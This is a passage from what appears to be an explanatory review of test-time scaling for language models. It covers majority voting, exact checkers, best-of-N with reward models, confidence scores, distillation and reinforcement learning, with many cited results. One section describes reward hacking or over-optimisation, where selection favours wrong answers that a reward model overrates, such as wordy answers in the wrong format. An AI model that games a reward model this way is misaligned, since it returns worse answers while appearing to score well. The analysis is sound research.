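| Above 70% | 8 | 5.8 points |

The groups contain different models and problems, so something other than difficulty could contribute to the pattern. But the pattern also appears in PaLM's results alone. PaLM gained 4.6 points on an easy set (94.7% greedy accuracy), 17.9 on GSM8K (56.5%) and 12.5 on AQuA (35.8%).

Some results seem to support a steady decline. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?*, Yeom, Park and colleagues (2026) drew 40 samples from four small models on each of 7,500 competition problems and counted how many it took for the majority answer to first be correct. The average rose with difficulty, and sharply at the highest of the five levels. But they counted every problem that the vote never solved as needing 40 samples, so part of the rise reflects more unsolved problems. They also found that wrong answers became more varied on harder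 problems, which makes it easier for a correct answer to win with a small share of the votes.

Voting over 40 samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer on 80.6% of problems in MATH-500, 62.5% in a harder contest, and 13.3% to 20.0% in two years of the AIME. These figures reflect how hard the tests are, but we can't tell how much voting helped without single-sample accuracy on the same problems.

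Difficulty is only part of the explanation, as PaLM's small gain on the four-letter puzzles showed. Another example comes from *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026), which grouped prose answers by meaning and returned one from the largest group. With up to 64 samples from Qwen2.5-3B, this did not improve answers to questions that mostly tested common misconceptions. The same method raised the model's accuracy on 200 MATH-500 problems by 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 13).

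## What happens when a checker or reward model picks the answer?

With an exact checker, accuracy equals coverage. A reward model can also raise accuracy, but beyond some number of samples accuracy may start to fall, because the highest-scoring answer is more and more often a wrong one that the reward model overrates. Experiments on fixed sets of problems show both effects directly. We mostly have to infer how distribution shift changes them, because these experiments don't move the problems away from the reward model's training data in a controlled way.

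### How good does a checker need to be?

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compares several ways of choosing among the same samples. A 1-billion-parameter model answered each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times. Hou's checker compared each answer with the official one, and Hou then made the checker less reliable by reversing some of its verdicts at random.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
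|---|---|
| One sample | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Exact checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |

The exact checker's 77.2% equals the coverage of the 32 samples. Hou's checker had the official answers, so it is only a stand-in for tools such as proof checkers, which can recognise a correct answer without being given it. Checking the format was almost useless, since about 94% of the model's responses had the right format and most of those were wrong.

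Reversing one verdict in ten cost the checker 43% of its possible gain. Suppose that a checker accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, and that the model solves a problem with probability p. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are then

(t/f) × p/(1 − p)

With 10% of verdicts reversed, t/f is 0.9/0.1, so the checker multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by nine. If 50% of samples are correct, 90% of accepted answers are correct, but that falls to 32% if 5% of samples are correct and 8% if 1% are. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept something, but it doesn't improve these odds. A shift that makes problems harder would therefore make accepted answers less likely to be correct, even if the checker's error rate stayed the same.

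The same faulty checker did much less harm in training. When Hou used it to reward correct answers during reinforcement learning, with 10% of its verdicts reversed, the model improved by 91% of the usual amount in one run and 106% in another. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so random errors largely cancel out, but a single wrong verdict can make selection fail.

### Can checked attempts replace a larger model?

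Programming is the main practical use of checkers, because a computer can run each candidate program on a set of tests. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight attempts by smaller versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. The system ran every program on some visible tests and kept those that passed. It then chose the remaining program to which the model had given the highest average log-probability per token. The chosen program was judged correct or incorrect using separate hidden tests.

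| Model and attempts | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, eight attempts | 74.2% | 87.5% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| 7B, eight attempts | 77.8% | 89.4% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| 14B, eight attempts | 79.4% | 89.5% | 33.9% | 66.3% |
| 32B, one attempt | 77.9% | 85.1% | 27.1% | 56.6% |

The 7B model practically tied with the 32B model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, differing by less than one problem, and was clearly ahead on the other two sets. It also needed less than a quarter of the memory and finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster, since the hardware could generate eight programs in parallel. However, the larger model had only one attempt, so these results don't show that the two models are equally good when both can use tests.

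Extra attempts helped because the smaller model could usually solve the same tasks, only less reliably. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model was 8.7 percentage points behind the 32B model with one attempt, but its coverage with 50 attempts was only 1.4 points lower. Galanti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to about one bit per parameter. Its single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.2 to 8.3 points, while its coverage with 50 attempts changed by at most 1.5 points. Two to four checked attempts were enough to make up for the loss. This suggests that checking several attempts with tests could also help after a distribution shift that makes a model less reliable on tasks it can still solve, although compression is not itself a distribution shift.

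On LiveCodeBench, coverage with 50 attempts varied by 13.1 points between model sizes, compared with 1.3 to 2.4 points on the other sets. For 57% of the problems, a compressed version of the 7B model wrote no correct program in 500 attempts. All 175 problems date from August 2024 or later, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. But they are also harder than those in the other sets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

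### When tests miss mistakes

A program can pass every visible test and still be wrong. With 50 attempts per task, the compressed 27B model wrote at least one correct program for 72.3% of the BigCodeBench tasks, but the selected program was correct for only 63.4%. On LiveCodeBench, where the main difficulty was writing a correct program, the gap between these two rates was half a percentage point.

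BigCodeBench doesn't divide its tests into visible and hidden ones, so Galanti and colleagues split each task's tests into two groups. The system could therefore choose programs using tests that an expert had written for that task. Someone with a new programming problem often has no such tests, so they could gain less. The hidden tests may also miss mistakes. If they do, the reported accuracy is too high, and extra attempts give the system more chances to find a wrong program that passes every test.

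The model can write its own tests, but they are weaker than expert tests. With 50 attempts, the compressed 7B model scored 67.9% on BigCodeBench using the expert tests and 53.5% using its own. The lower score is below what the 32B model scored with a single attempt. On the other three benchmarks, using its own tests lowered the score by only 1.3 to 4.3 points. The system used CodeT, which groups programs that behave alike on the tests and favours large groups that pass many of them.

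To find out what went wrong, Galanti and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 500 and considered an ideal selector, one that made the best possible use of the test results. It would have beaten CodeT by 4.3 to 7.7 points but still fallen 5.4 to 18.6 points short of coverage, because some correct and incorrect programs gave identical results on every test. This problem could get worse on an unfamiliar task, since a model that misunderstands the task may build the same misunderstanding into its tests.

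### Why can more samples make a reward model's choice worse?

A reward model's score reflects an answer's quality plus some error. Choosing the highest score therefore favours good answers, but it also favours answers whose quality the reward model overestimates. Such answers may be too rare to matter in a small sample, but a larger sample is more likely to contain one, and it will be chosen if its score is the highest. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality reward hacking or over-optimisation.

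Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and score 7. Most wrong answers score 3, but a few are long, confident and well organised, and score 10. Best-of-N succeeds if the N samples include a correct answer and none of the overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ if 1% of all samples are overrated wrong answers, and 0.95ᴺ − 0.45ᴺ if 5% are.

| Samples | 1% overrated | 5% overrated |
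|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 92% | 66% |
| 32 | 72% | 19% |
| 128 | 28% | Under 1% |
| 512 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

In both columns, the model is right half the time on a single sample, and coverage approaches 100% as samples are added. The columns differ only in the share of overrated answers. If a shift raised that share from 1% to 5%, the best number of samples would fall from six to four, and accuracy with 32 samples would fall by 53 percentage points.

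### Competing upper tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With two samples, accuracy improves if a typical correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a typical wrong one. With very many samples, the result depends on the upper tails, meaning the rare answers with extremely high scores. This gives four possible patterns:

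| Does a correct answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Whose upper tail wins? | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Rises |
| No | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls |

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the means decide what happens at first and the standard deviations decide what happens eventually. Accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean score, μ_c, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

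N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

N* is very sensitive to the scorer's quality. When the standard deviations differ by 0.5, N* is about 3,000 if the means differ by 2, but only about 7 if they differ by 1. A shift that halved the reward model's average preference for correct answers could therefore turn a safe number of samples into a harmful one. The formula leaves out how often the model answers correctly, so it gives only a rough scale for the best N.

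Even when enough samples would make the top-scoring answer almost certain to be correct, failures become rarer more slowly than the exponential rate an exact checker gives. If scores follow a bell curve, the failure rate on a problem falls roughly as 1/N^k, where k = (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1. If the standard deviation of scores is 20% larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, k is 0.44, and halving the failure rate takes nearly five times as many samples (ignoring slower-changing terms).

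To see which pattern real scores follow, Yano and colleagues ran six reward models on answers released by Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers usually had the higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and under that condition accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. In about 11% of cases the wrong answers had the higher mean, so best-of-N would lower accuracy from the start.

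Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop sampling. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the curve with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the number of samples has passed N*. The rule raised accuracy and saved computation when one reward model's choices got worse with more samples, but it did not raise accuracy when more samples were helping. The rule relies on correct answers having the higher mean, and a shift could break that assumption without any sign in the scores.

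### When is there a best number of samples?

In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a model simple enough to solve by hand. A program learns to predict a number from noisy examples. For each new case, it draws k predictions from a bell curve, and a judge scores each one by how close it is to the judge's own estimate of the right number.

Suppose the true number is 10 and the predictions have a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected squared error of one prediction is 5. If the judge's estimate is 13, choosing the best of two or three predictions reduces the error to about 2.7, because the judge tends to pick larger predictions and the average prediction was too low. With many samples, however, one will be very close to 13, the judge will choose it, and the error will approach 9. If the judge's estimate were exactly right,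 the error would keep falling with the number of samples k, in proportion to 1/k².

Halder and Pehlevan let the judge choose a prediction with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is its score, instead of always picking the highest score. The temperature T controls the choice among finished answers, not the generation of text. At a high T, the scores barely affect the choice, while a low T amplifies any error in the judge's estimate, so an intermediate value can work best. They also show that when the judge's estimate is close to the truth, error falls steadily as the number of samples, k, grows, but when the estimate is far enough off, error is lowest at a finite k. The benefit of more samples relative to more training data shrinks as the task gets noisier.

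Halder and Pehlevan checked these results with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. When Mistral-7B scored the answers with a simple prompt, the error was lowest at a finite number of samples, k. With a stronger reward model, which checks each step of a solution, the error of several models fell almost steadily as k grew. Halder and Pehlevan present these tests as qualitative support, since the formulas for the simple model don't predict the best k for a language model.

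### From the peak to 512 samples

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures the decline most clearly. Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that goes well beyond mathematics. A small reward model, trained on ratings of chatbot conversations, picked one of N answers to each question, with N ranging from 1 to 512. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512, for this reward model and two alternatives.

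| Selected by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy fell from its peak by about a tenth on GSM8K, a quarter on MATH-500 and nine tenths on BIG-Bench Hard. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two other small reward models, so the problem isn't specific to one model.

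The penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on Llama's answers to GSM8K training questions. The network should be less accurate on answers unlike those, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result. In the "penalty alone" condition, it ignores the reward model's score and picks the most familiar answer. Training the network doesn't require knowing the correct answers or collecting human ratings.

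On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline and had the highest peak. It worked best with a penalty weight of 60% to 80%. When the second network learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's activity, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, so a general measure of novelty was not enough. On the other two tests, the penalty alone did better than the combination, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model's scores were too unreliable there to include.

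Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty helps in a simplified setting, where the reward model's errors are unrelated to an answer's true quality. If a is the standard deviation of the quality and b that of the errors, ordinary best-of-N achieves this share of the best possible improvement:

1 / √(1 + b²/a²)

When a and b are equal, the share is 71%. The share doesn't depend on N, so the expected quality of the chosen answer still rises with more samples. This explains why part of the gain is lost with a faulty reward model, but not why accuracy falls. The competing-tails account can explain the fall because, in it, the scores of wrong answers can vary more than those of correct ones.

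### Does the decline come from distribution shift?

The three drops, like the results of the multilingual best-of-eight experiment, don't isolate the effect of distribution shift on the reward model. Yu and colleagues call MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard out-of-distribution relative to the GSM8K questions they used to train the penalty. The reward model didn't have that training, and its reference set was a collection of chatbot conversations, so GSM8K may also be out-of-distribution for it. The three tests also differ in difficulty and format.

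The penalty results test distribution shift more directly. A penalty trained on GSM8K answers reduced the decline on two other kinds of problem, though less completely when combined with the reward model. But part of its benefit may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after a special marker, and in the examples Yu and colleagues discuss, the reward model gave high scores to wordy answers without the marker. The penalty moved one of these, a wrong answer to a problem about laundry, from first out of 1,000 to 996th. It also moved a correct answer about a pet shop, which had the marker, from 976th to first.

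Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems many answers contain the right number in the wrong format, and that the penalty filters these out. The low scores on the other tests also suggest a formatting problem. The best result on MATH-500 was 13.6%, while a smaller Llama model from the same series got about 27% with a single sample in Bay and Yearick's log. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, so random guessing should score far above 1.7%. Some of the decline may therefore have happened because the reward model picked answers that the grading program couldn't read, rather than answers with worse reasoning.

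### When no answer is good enough

If none of the samples is acceptable, best-of-N returns the least bad one. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so their scores can rank answers without showing whether any is good. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject all the options and trained a reward model in which a score above zero means "acceptable".

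Their system samples in small batches and stops when an answer passes the threshold. If none does, it can decline to answer or refer the question to a person. In a test based on film reviews, ordinary best-of-N let through more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. The threshold reduced such failures by 70%.

A threshold is useful when a shift leaves the model unable to produce a correct answer, because more samples then only add wrong answers. But each extra sample is still another chance for the reward model to accept a bad answer. If it wrongly accepts 2% of unacceptable answers, at least one of 32 unacceptable answers will pass 48% of the time. Rho and Lee did not test whether the threshold stays accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

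### Choosing the most confident answer

A system can also choose without a separate scorer, by using the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens as it writes. One common measure takes the K most probable tokens at each step, with probabilities P₁ to P_K, and calculates

−(1/K) Σ log Pⱼ

It then averages this over the whole answer. The value is high when one token has almost all the probability. With K = 2, for example, it is 0.7 if the two tokens have 50% each and 2.3 if they have 99% and 1%. This measure takes almost no extra compute and, unlike voting, works for programs and essays.

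Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, compared confidence scores for correct and wrong programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for LiveCodeBench problems. Across all the problems, correct programs had higher average confidence. On problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had the higher average, at 9.03 against 8.79 for correct ones. The wrong programs also had a long tail of very high confidence scores.

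When wrong answers have a higher mean confidence and a heavier upper tail than correct ones, accuracy falls from the start as N grows. Choosing the most confident of many answers should therefore make results worse on hard problems, even while it improves them on easy ones. This is an inference from the two distributions, not a measured decline. The distributions also combine answers to many problems, whereas selection compares answers to the same problem, so part of the difference in confidence could arise because the model is more confident on problems it rarely solves.

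Kong and colleagues suggest that very high confidence near the start of a solution often means that the model has settled on one approach too early. Their alternative score is the average confidence near the end of the reasoning minus a multiple of the confidence near the start. On the hard problems, correct programs had a higher average score than wrong ones, and the distribution of scores for wrong programs no longer had a long tail. Using this score to choose among programs raised accuracy on the whole set to 69.7%, from 65.7% for a single sample.

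## Why do samples repeat the same mistake, and does more variety help?

Samples repeat a mistake when the model gives one wrong answer a high probability, and post-training can increase that probability. Adding variety, through a higher temperature, different prompts or different models, can raise the chance that at least one sample is correct. Variety helps a majority vote only if it makes the correct answer the most common one. One study of post-training measures repeated mistakes directly on shifted problems. The experiments on variety don't compare familiar problems with shifted ones, so any conclusion about how variety works under shift is an inference.

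### Learning from a teacher that has the solution

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, studied a version in which both are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a correct solution. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A common measure of the mismatch is the forward KL divergence,

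Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and pᵢ is the student's. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher favours.

Such mismatches are common because the teacher has information that the student lacks. A teacher with the solution to the egg problem in its prompt might go straight to 9 × 2, while the student still has to work out how many eggs are left. Jukić and Titov looked at the 10% of positions where the original model was least certain of the next token. At 27% of them, the teacher gave its top token a probability of at least 80% and the student gave that token at most 10%.

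With forward KL, a token's weight in the training update is qᵢ, the teacher's probability for that token, however low the student's probability pᵢ is. If the teacher gives a token 90% and the student gives it 1%, the weight is 0.9. Jukić and Titov's method, GeoSD, replaces forward KL with the squared Hellinger divergence, which makes the weight ½√(pᵢqᵢ), or about 0.05 in this example. GeoSD also penalises the student for moving far from a recent copy of itself and scales each update by its effect on the student's predictions.

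They trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems from the DAPO-Math collection. They then tested it on new problems from the same collection, on four other mathematics sets (two years of the AIME, AMC 2023 and MATH-500) and on three sets of programming tasks. The table shows single-sample accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | DAPO-Math | Other mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
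| No further training | 61.4% | 51.9% | 46.6% |
| Imitating written solutions | 80.8% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.9% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| Distillation with forward KL | 84.1% | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| GeoSD | 82.7% | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Forward KL gave the largest gain on DAPO-Math but lowered accuracy on the other mathematics sets by 8.1 points. It also lowered accuracy on those sets for two other models, by 4.6 and 5.9 points. All the mathematics sets consist of competition problems, so they differ mainly in source and difficulty. The programming tasks differ more, and forward KL lowered accuracy on them too.

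Repeated sampling also helped less after training with forward KL than after GeoSD. On the four shifted mathematics sets, going from 1 to 32 samples raised coverage by 3.5 points after forward KL and by 7.5 points after GeoSD, in a single run of each. A vote can't be right unless at least one sample is, so voting among 32 samples could add no more than these gains to the accuracy of a single sample.

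Samples from the forward KL model often agreed on a wrong answer. Jukić and Titov call it false consensus when at least 12 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer. Among problems where the most common answer was wrong, false consensus was most frequent with forward KL and least frequent with GeoSD. Across problems, as the share of samples that agreed rose from just above 60% towards 100%, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 60% to 89% with GeoSD but fell from 53% to 43% with forward KL.

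A similar concentration appeared in single tokens. Where the original model was least certain, training with forward KL quickly concentrated the student's probability on the teacher's top token. GeoSD also made that token the most likely, but left more probability on the alternatives. The stronger concentration might explain why samples from the forward KL model repeated mistakes, but Jukić and Titov note that they found an association without establishing a cause. Preserving alternatives also may not fully explain GeoSD's accuracy. Switching to the Hellinger divergence alone, without the penalty or the scaled updates, gave 52.4% on the shifted mathematics sets, barely above the original model.

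In forward KL training, smaller updates or earlier stopping recovered accuracy on the shifted sets but reduced the gain on DAPO-Math. Accuracy on the shifted sets never exceeded the original model's.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow coverage?

In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares each answer's mark with the average for its group. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their marks are the same and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, this happens 92% of the time on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training can't push beyond the model's limits, because the model learns nothing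 from the problems that most need new reasoning.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a long debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compares models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and can lose some rarer ones.

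In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, which they treat as out-of-distribution.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, coverage with 256 | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, coverage with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
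| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 steps, coverage had fallen by 5.2 points on Omni-MATH but by only 0.8 on MATH-500, which is four problems out of 500. MATH-500 is also much easier, and coverage there was near its ceiling, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the shift protected the model. The gain from drawing 256 samples instead of one shrank more, from 59 points to 36 on Omni-MATH and from 62 to 19 on MATH-500, mostly because single samples had become more accurate.

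On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the original model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. By contrast, a model that had learned from the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had higher coverage than the original at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues interpret this as evidence that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

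### Replies to the narrowing claim

One objection is that coverage counts lucky guesses as correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that by this measure reinforcement learning helps at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the solutions to 25 grade-school problems that the original model rarely solved. They found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing may matter more on harder tests with short answers.

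Other researchers reply that the right training can add solutions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes ProRL, which trained for much longer and reported solutions that sampling the original model did not reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, but as training went on, the model stopped solving more and more of the others. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that coverage on two benchmarks rose for a while but ended lower than it started.

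Yang (2026) replies in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* that the curves may not really cross. Coverage estimates for neighbouring numbers of samples reuse the same answers, so a visible crossing can easily be noise. Yang tested nine public models at the usual limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several models.

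The limit on answer length can also change the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model ran out of room on 31% of its answers and a trained version on 12%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so part of the trained model's apparent advantage came from writing shorter answers. (Jukić and Titov used a similar limit, so unfinished answers may also account for some of the differences between their methods.)

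Yang then ran a cleaner test with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one of the models' training sets. Two small trained models, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind their original after somewhere between 11 and 63 samples. The test did not establish that two larger ones, with 7 billion, fell behind. One of the small models, ProRL's, solved about 11 problems that the original had failed in 128 attempts, but never solved 33 that the original had solved at least once. Both sides of the debate can therefore be partly right about the same model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reaches a similar position by proving that a crossing must occur under some conditions and is absent under others.

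### How a wrong answer takes over

In Yang's experiments, the loss of coverage came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the trained model no longer solved at all. On most other hard problems, training helped. For example, the original model solved each of two problems from the 2024 AIME in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL's model succeeded in 105 attempts on one problem and in none on the other.

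On the unsolved problems, the model often repeated one wrong answer rather than simply becoming confused. Almost every attempt ended normally, and in the cleaner test a single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of attempts, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the model still solved. In about half the cases, that answer was also the original model's most common wrong answer. On one olympiad problem, 125 of 128 attempts gave 89/125 instead of the correct 179/250. The model took the step that leads to the correct answer, but then returned to a simpler calculation.

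Beginning the model's answer with part of a correct solution rarely helped. Yang tried this on nine of these problems, using solutions from the original model. With the first 128 tokens, none of the 288 attempts succeeded. Even with 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution, only 17% did.

Yang explains the split with a formula for an idealised kind of reinforcement learning. After training, the probability of each text is proportional to

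(original probability)^(1/τ) × exp(r/λ)

where r is 1 for a correct text and 0 for a wrong one, and τ and λ set the strength of the two effects. The second factor rewards correct texts. The first, when its exponent is above 1, favours texts that were already common. Suppose that the exponent is 2, the reward multiplies correct texts by 5, and a problem has one correct text with an original probability of 10%. If a single wrong text has the other 90%, training lowers the correct one to 6%. If 90 wrong texts have 1% each, training raises it to 85%. Whether the errors were scattered or concentrated before training can therefore decide whether the model improves or gets stuck.

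Yang also trained several copies of one small model. Over 256 samples per problem, GRPO reduced the average number of different answers from 18 to about 4 and raised the most common answer's share from 51% to between 83% and 85%. Training on written solutions left about 9 different answers and a share of 69%. On 3,000 new problems, all four GRPO copies solved fewer problems than the original model after roughly 200 samples, though the gap was only 10 to 17 problems by 4,096 samples. The copy trained on written solutions stayed ahead of the original throughout. But in Jukić and Titov's experiment, imitating written solutions caused the largest drop on shifted mathematics, so a training method's effect can't be reliably predicted from its name.

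This concentration limits how much voting can improve accuracy. If the most common answer has an average share s of the samples, unlimited voting can raise accuracy by at most 1 − s, and it reaches that limit only if the most common answer is always correct. The limit is 49 points for Yang's original model and 15 to 17 for the GRPO copies. Accuracy with voting can still rise if single-sample accuracy improves by more than the gain from voting shrinks.

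### Why variety suits coverage better than voting

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct, so trying different approaches can raise it. Suppose one prompt solves a problem 20% of the time, another never does, and we don't know which is which. Drawing ten samples from one prompt chosen at random solves the problem 45% of the time, while drawing five from each solves it 67% of the time. In general, spreading samples evenly over several prompts never gives lower coverage than using one chosen at random for all of them. But it can do worse than using the best prompt for every sample, which here would succeed 89% of the time.

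The effect of variety on a vote depends on how it changes the probabilities of the answers relative to each other. The table gives the probabilities of the correct answer and two wrong answers for two pairs of prompts.

| Prompts used | Correct | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Result of many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | Wrong |
| Prompt 2 | 40% | 10% | 50% | Wrong |
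| Half each of 1 and 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | Right |
| Prompt 3 | 50% | 40% | 10% | Right |
| Prompt 4 | 20% | 70% | 10% | Wrong |
| Half each of 3 and 4 | 35% | 55% | 10% | Wrong |

Mixing prompts 1 and 2 helps because they lead to different mistakes. Mixing prompts 3 and 4 makes the vote wrong when prompt 3 alone would have given the right answer, because both prompts lead to the same mistake and prompt 4 leads to it more often. Coverage approaches 100% in every row.

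### Varied prompts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, found this difference between coverage and voting in practice. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each question 100 times, either with the same prompt or with a different suggestion for solving the problem added each time. In the most varied condition, the suggestions came from four models, but GPT-4o-mini still wrote all the answers. Coverage rose on all three tests:

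| Test | Same prompt | Varied suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9% | 95.1% |

Lucky guesses may explain some of the increase on the multiple-choice questions, but probably not on the programs.

The suggestions had to be relevant to help. Ideas for baking recipes didn't help with mathematics or programming, and neither did repeating the question word for word. Ideas about the problem itself worked best. On another set of programming tasks, varied instructions raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%, while coverage was 81.6% with added lines from a nonsense poem.

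When Wang, Chen and colleagues instead took a majority vote on MATH, the varied prompts did not consistently improve on a fixed prompt. This fits the earlier result that a vote converges to the most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

These tests did not include a shift. For shifted problems, the results suggest varying the prompts when an exact checker can pick out a correct answer, and being more cautious about doing so when a vote decides. Varied wording is most likely to help a vote when the wording causes the mistakes, as in the earlier example of a question that a model gets right under most wordings but not others.

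### A higher temperature

Temperature can change which answer is most common, as well as how much the samples vary. Suppose a model can reach a wrong answer through one text with a probability of 60%, and the correct answer through 40 texts with a probability of 1% each. The wrong answer wins the vote. If a higher temperature replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the total to 100%, the correct answer's share rises from 40% to 84%, because its many rare texts gain more than the single common one. (Real models apply temperature to each token, so the effect on whole texts is less simple.) A higher temperature can also make a wrong answer the most common, if many rare texts lead to it.

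In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on GSM8K and MATH. As the temperature rose, single samples became less accurate, but voting with enough samples became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower. A low temperature widens the leading answer's margin, so fewer samples can identify it, though it may be a worse answer.

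Li and colleagues' method adjusts the temperature for each question. It draws five samples and compares the top two answers. If the lead is small, it lowers the temperature so that the vote settles sooner, and if the lead is large, it raises the temperature to explore alternatives. With 40 samples per MATH problem, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average voting accuracy across ten starting temperatures from 51.8% to 53.2%. Accuracy at the best starting temperature barely changed, from 54.9% to 55.1%, so the method mainly protects against a badly chosen temperature. Li and colleagues did not test whether the best temperature changes under distribution shift.

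Raising the temperature may not undo the effects of post-training. Yue and colleagues raised it for a model trained with reinforcement learning until its output was as random as the original model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the original's. A higher temperature can bring out answers that a model still gives some probability, but it doesn't restore the original balance between right and wrong answers.

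### A test in competition

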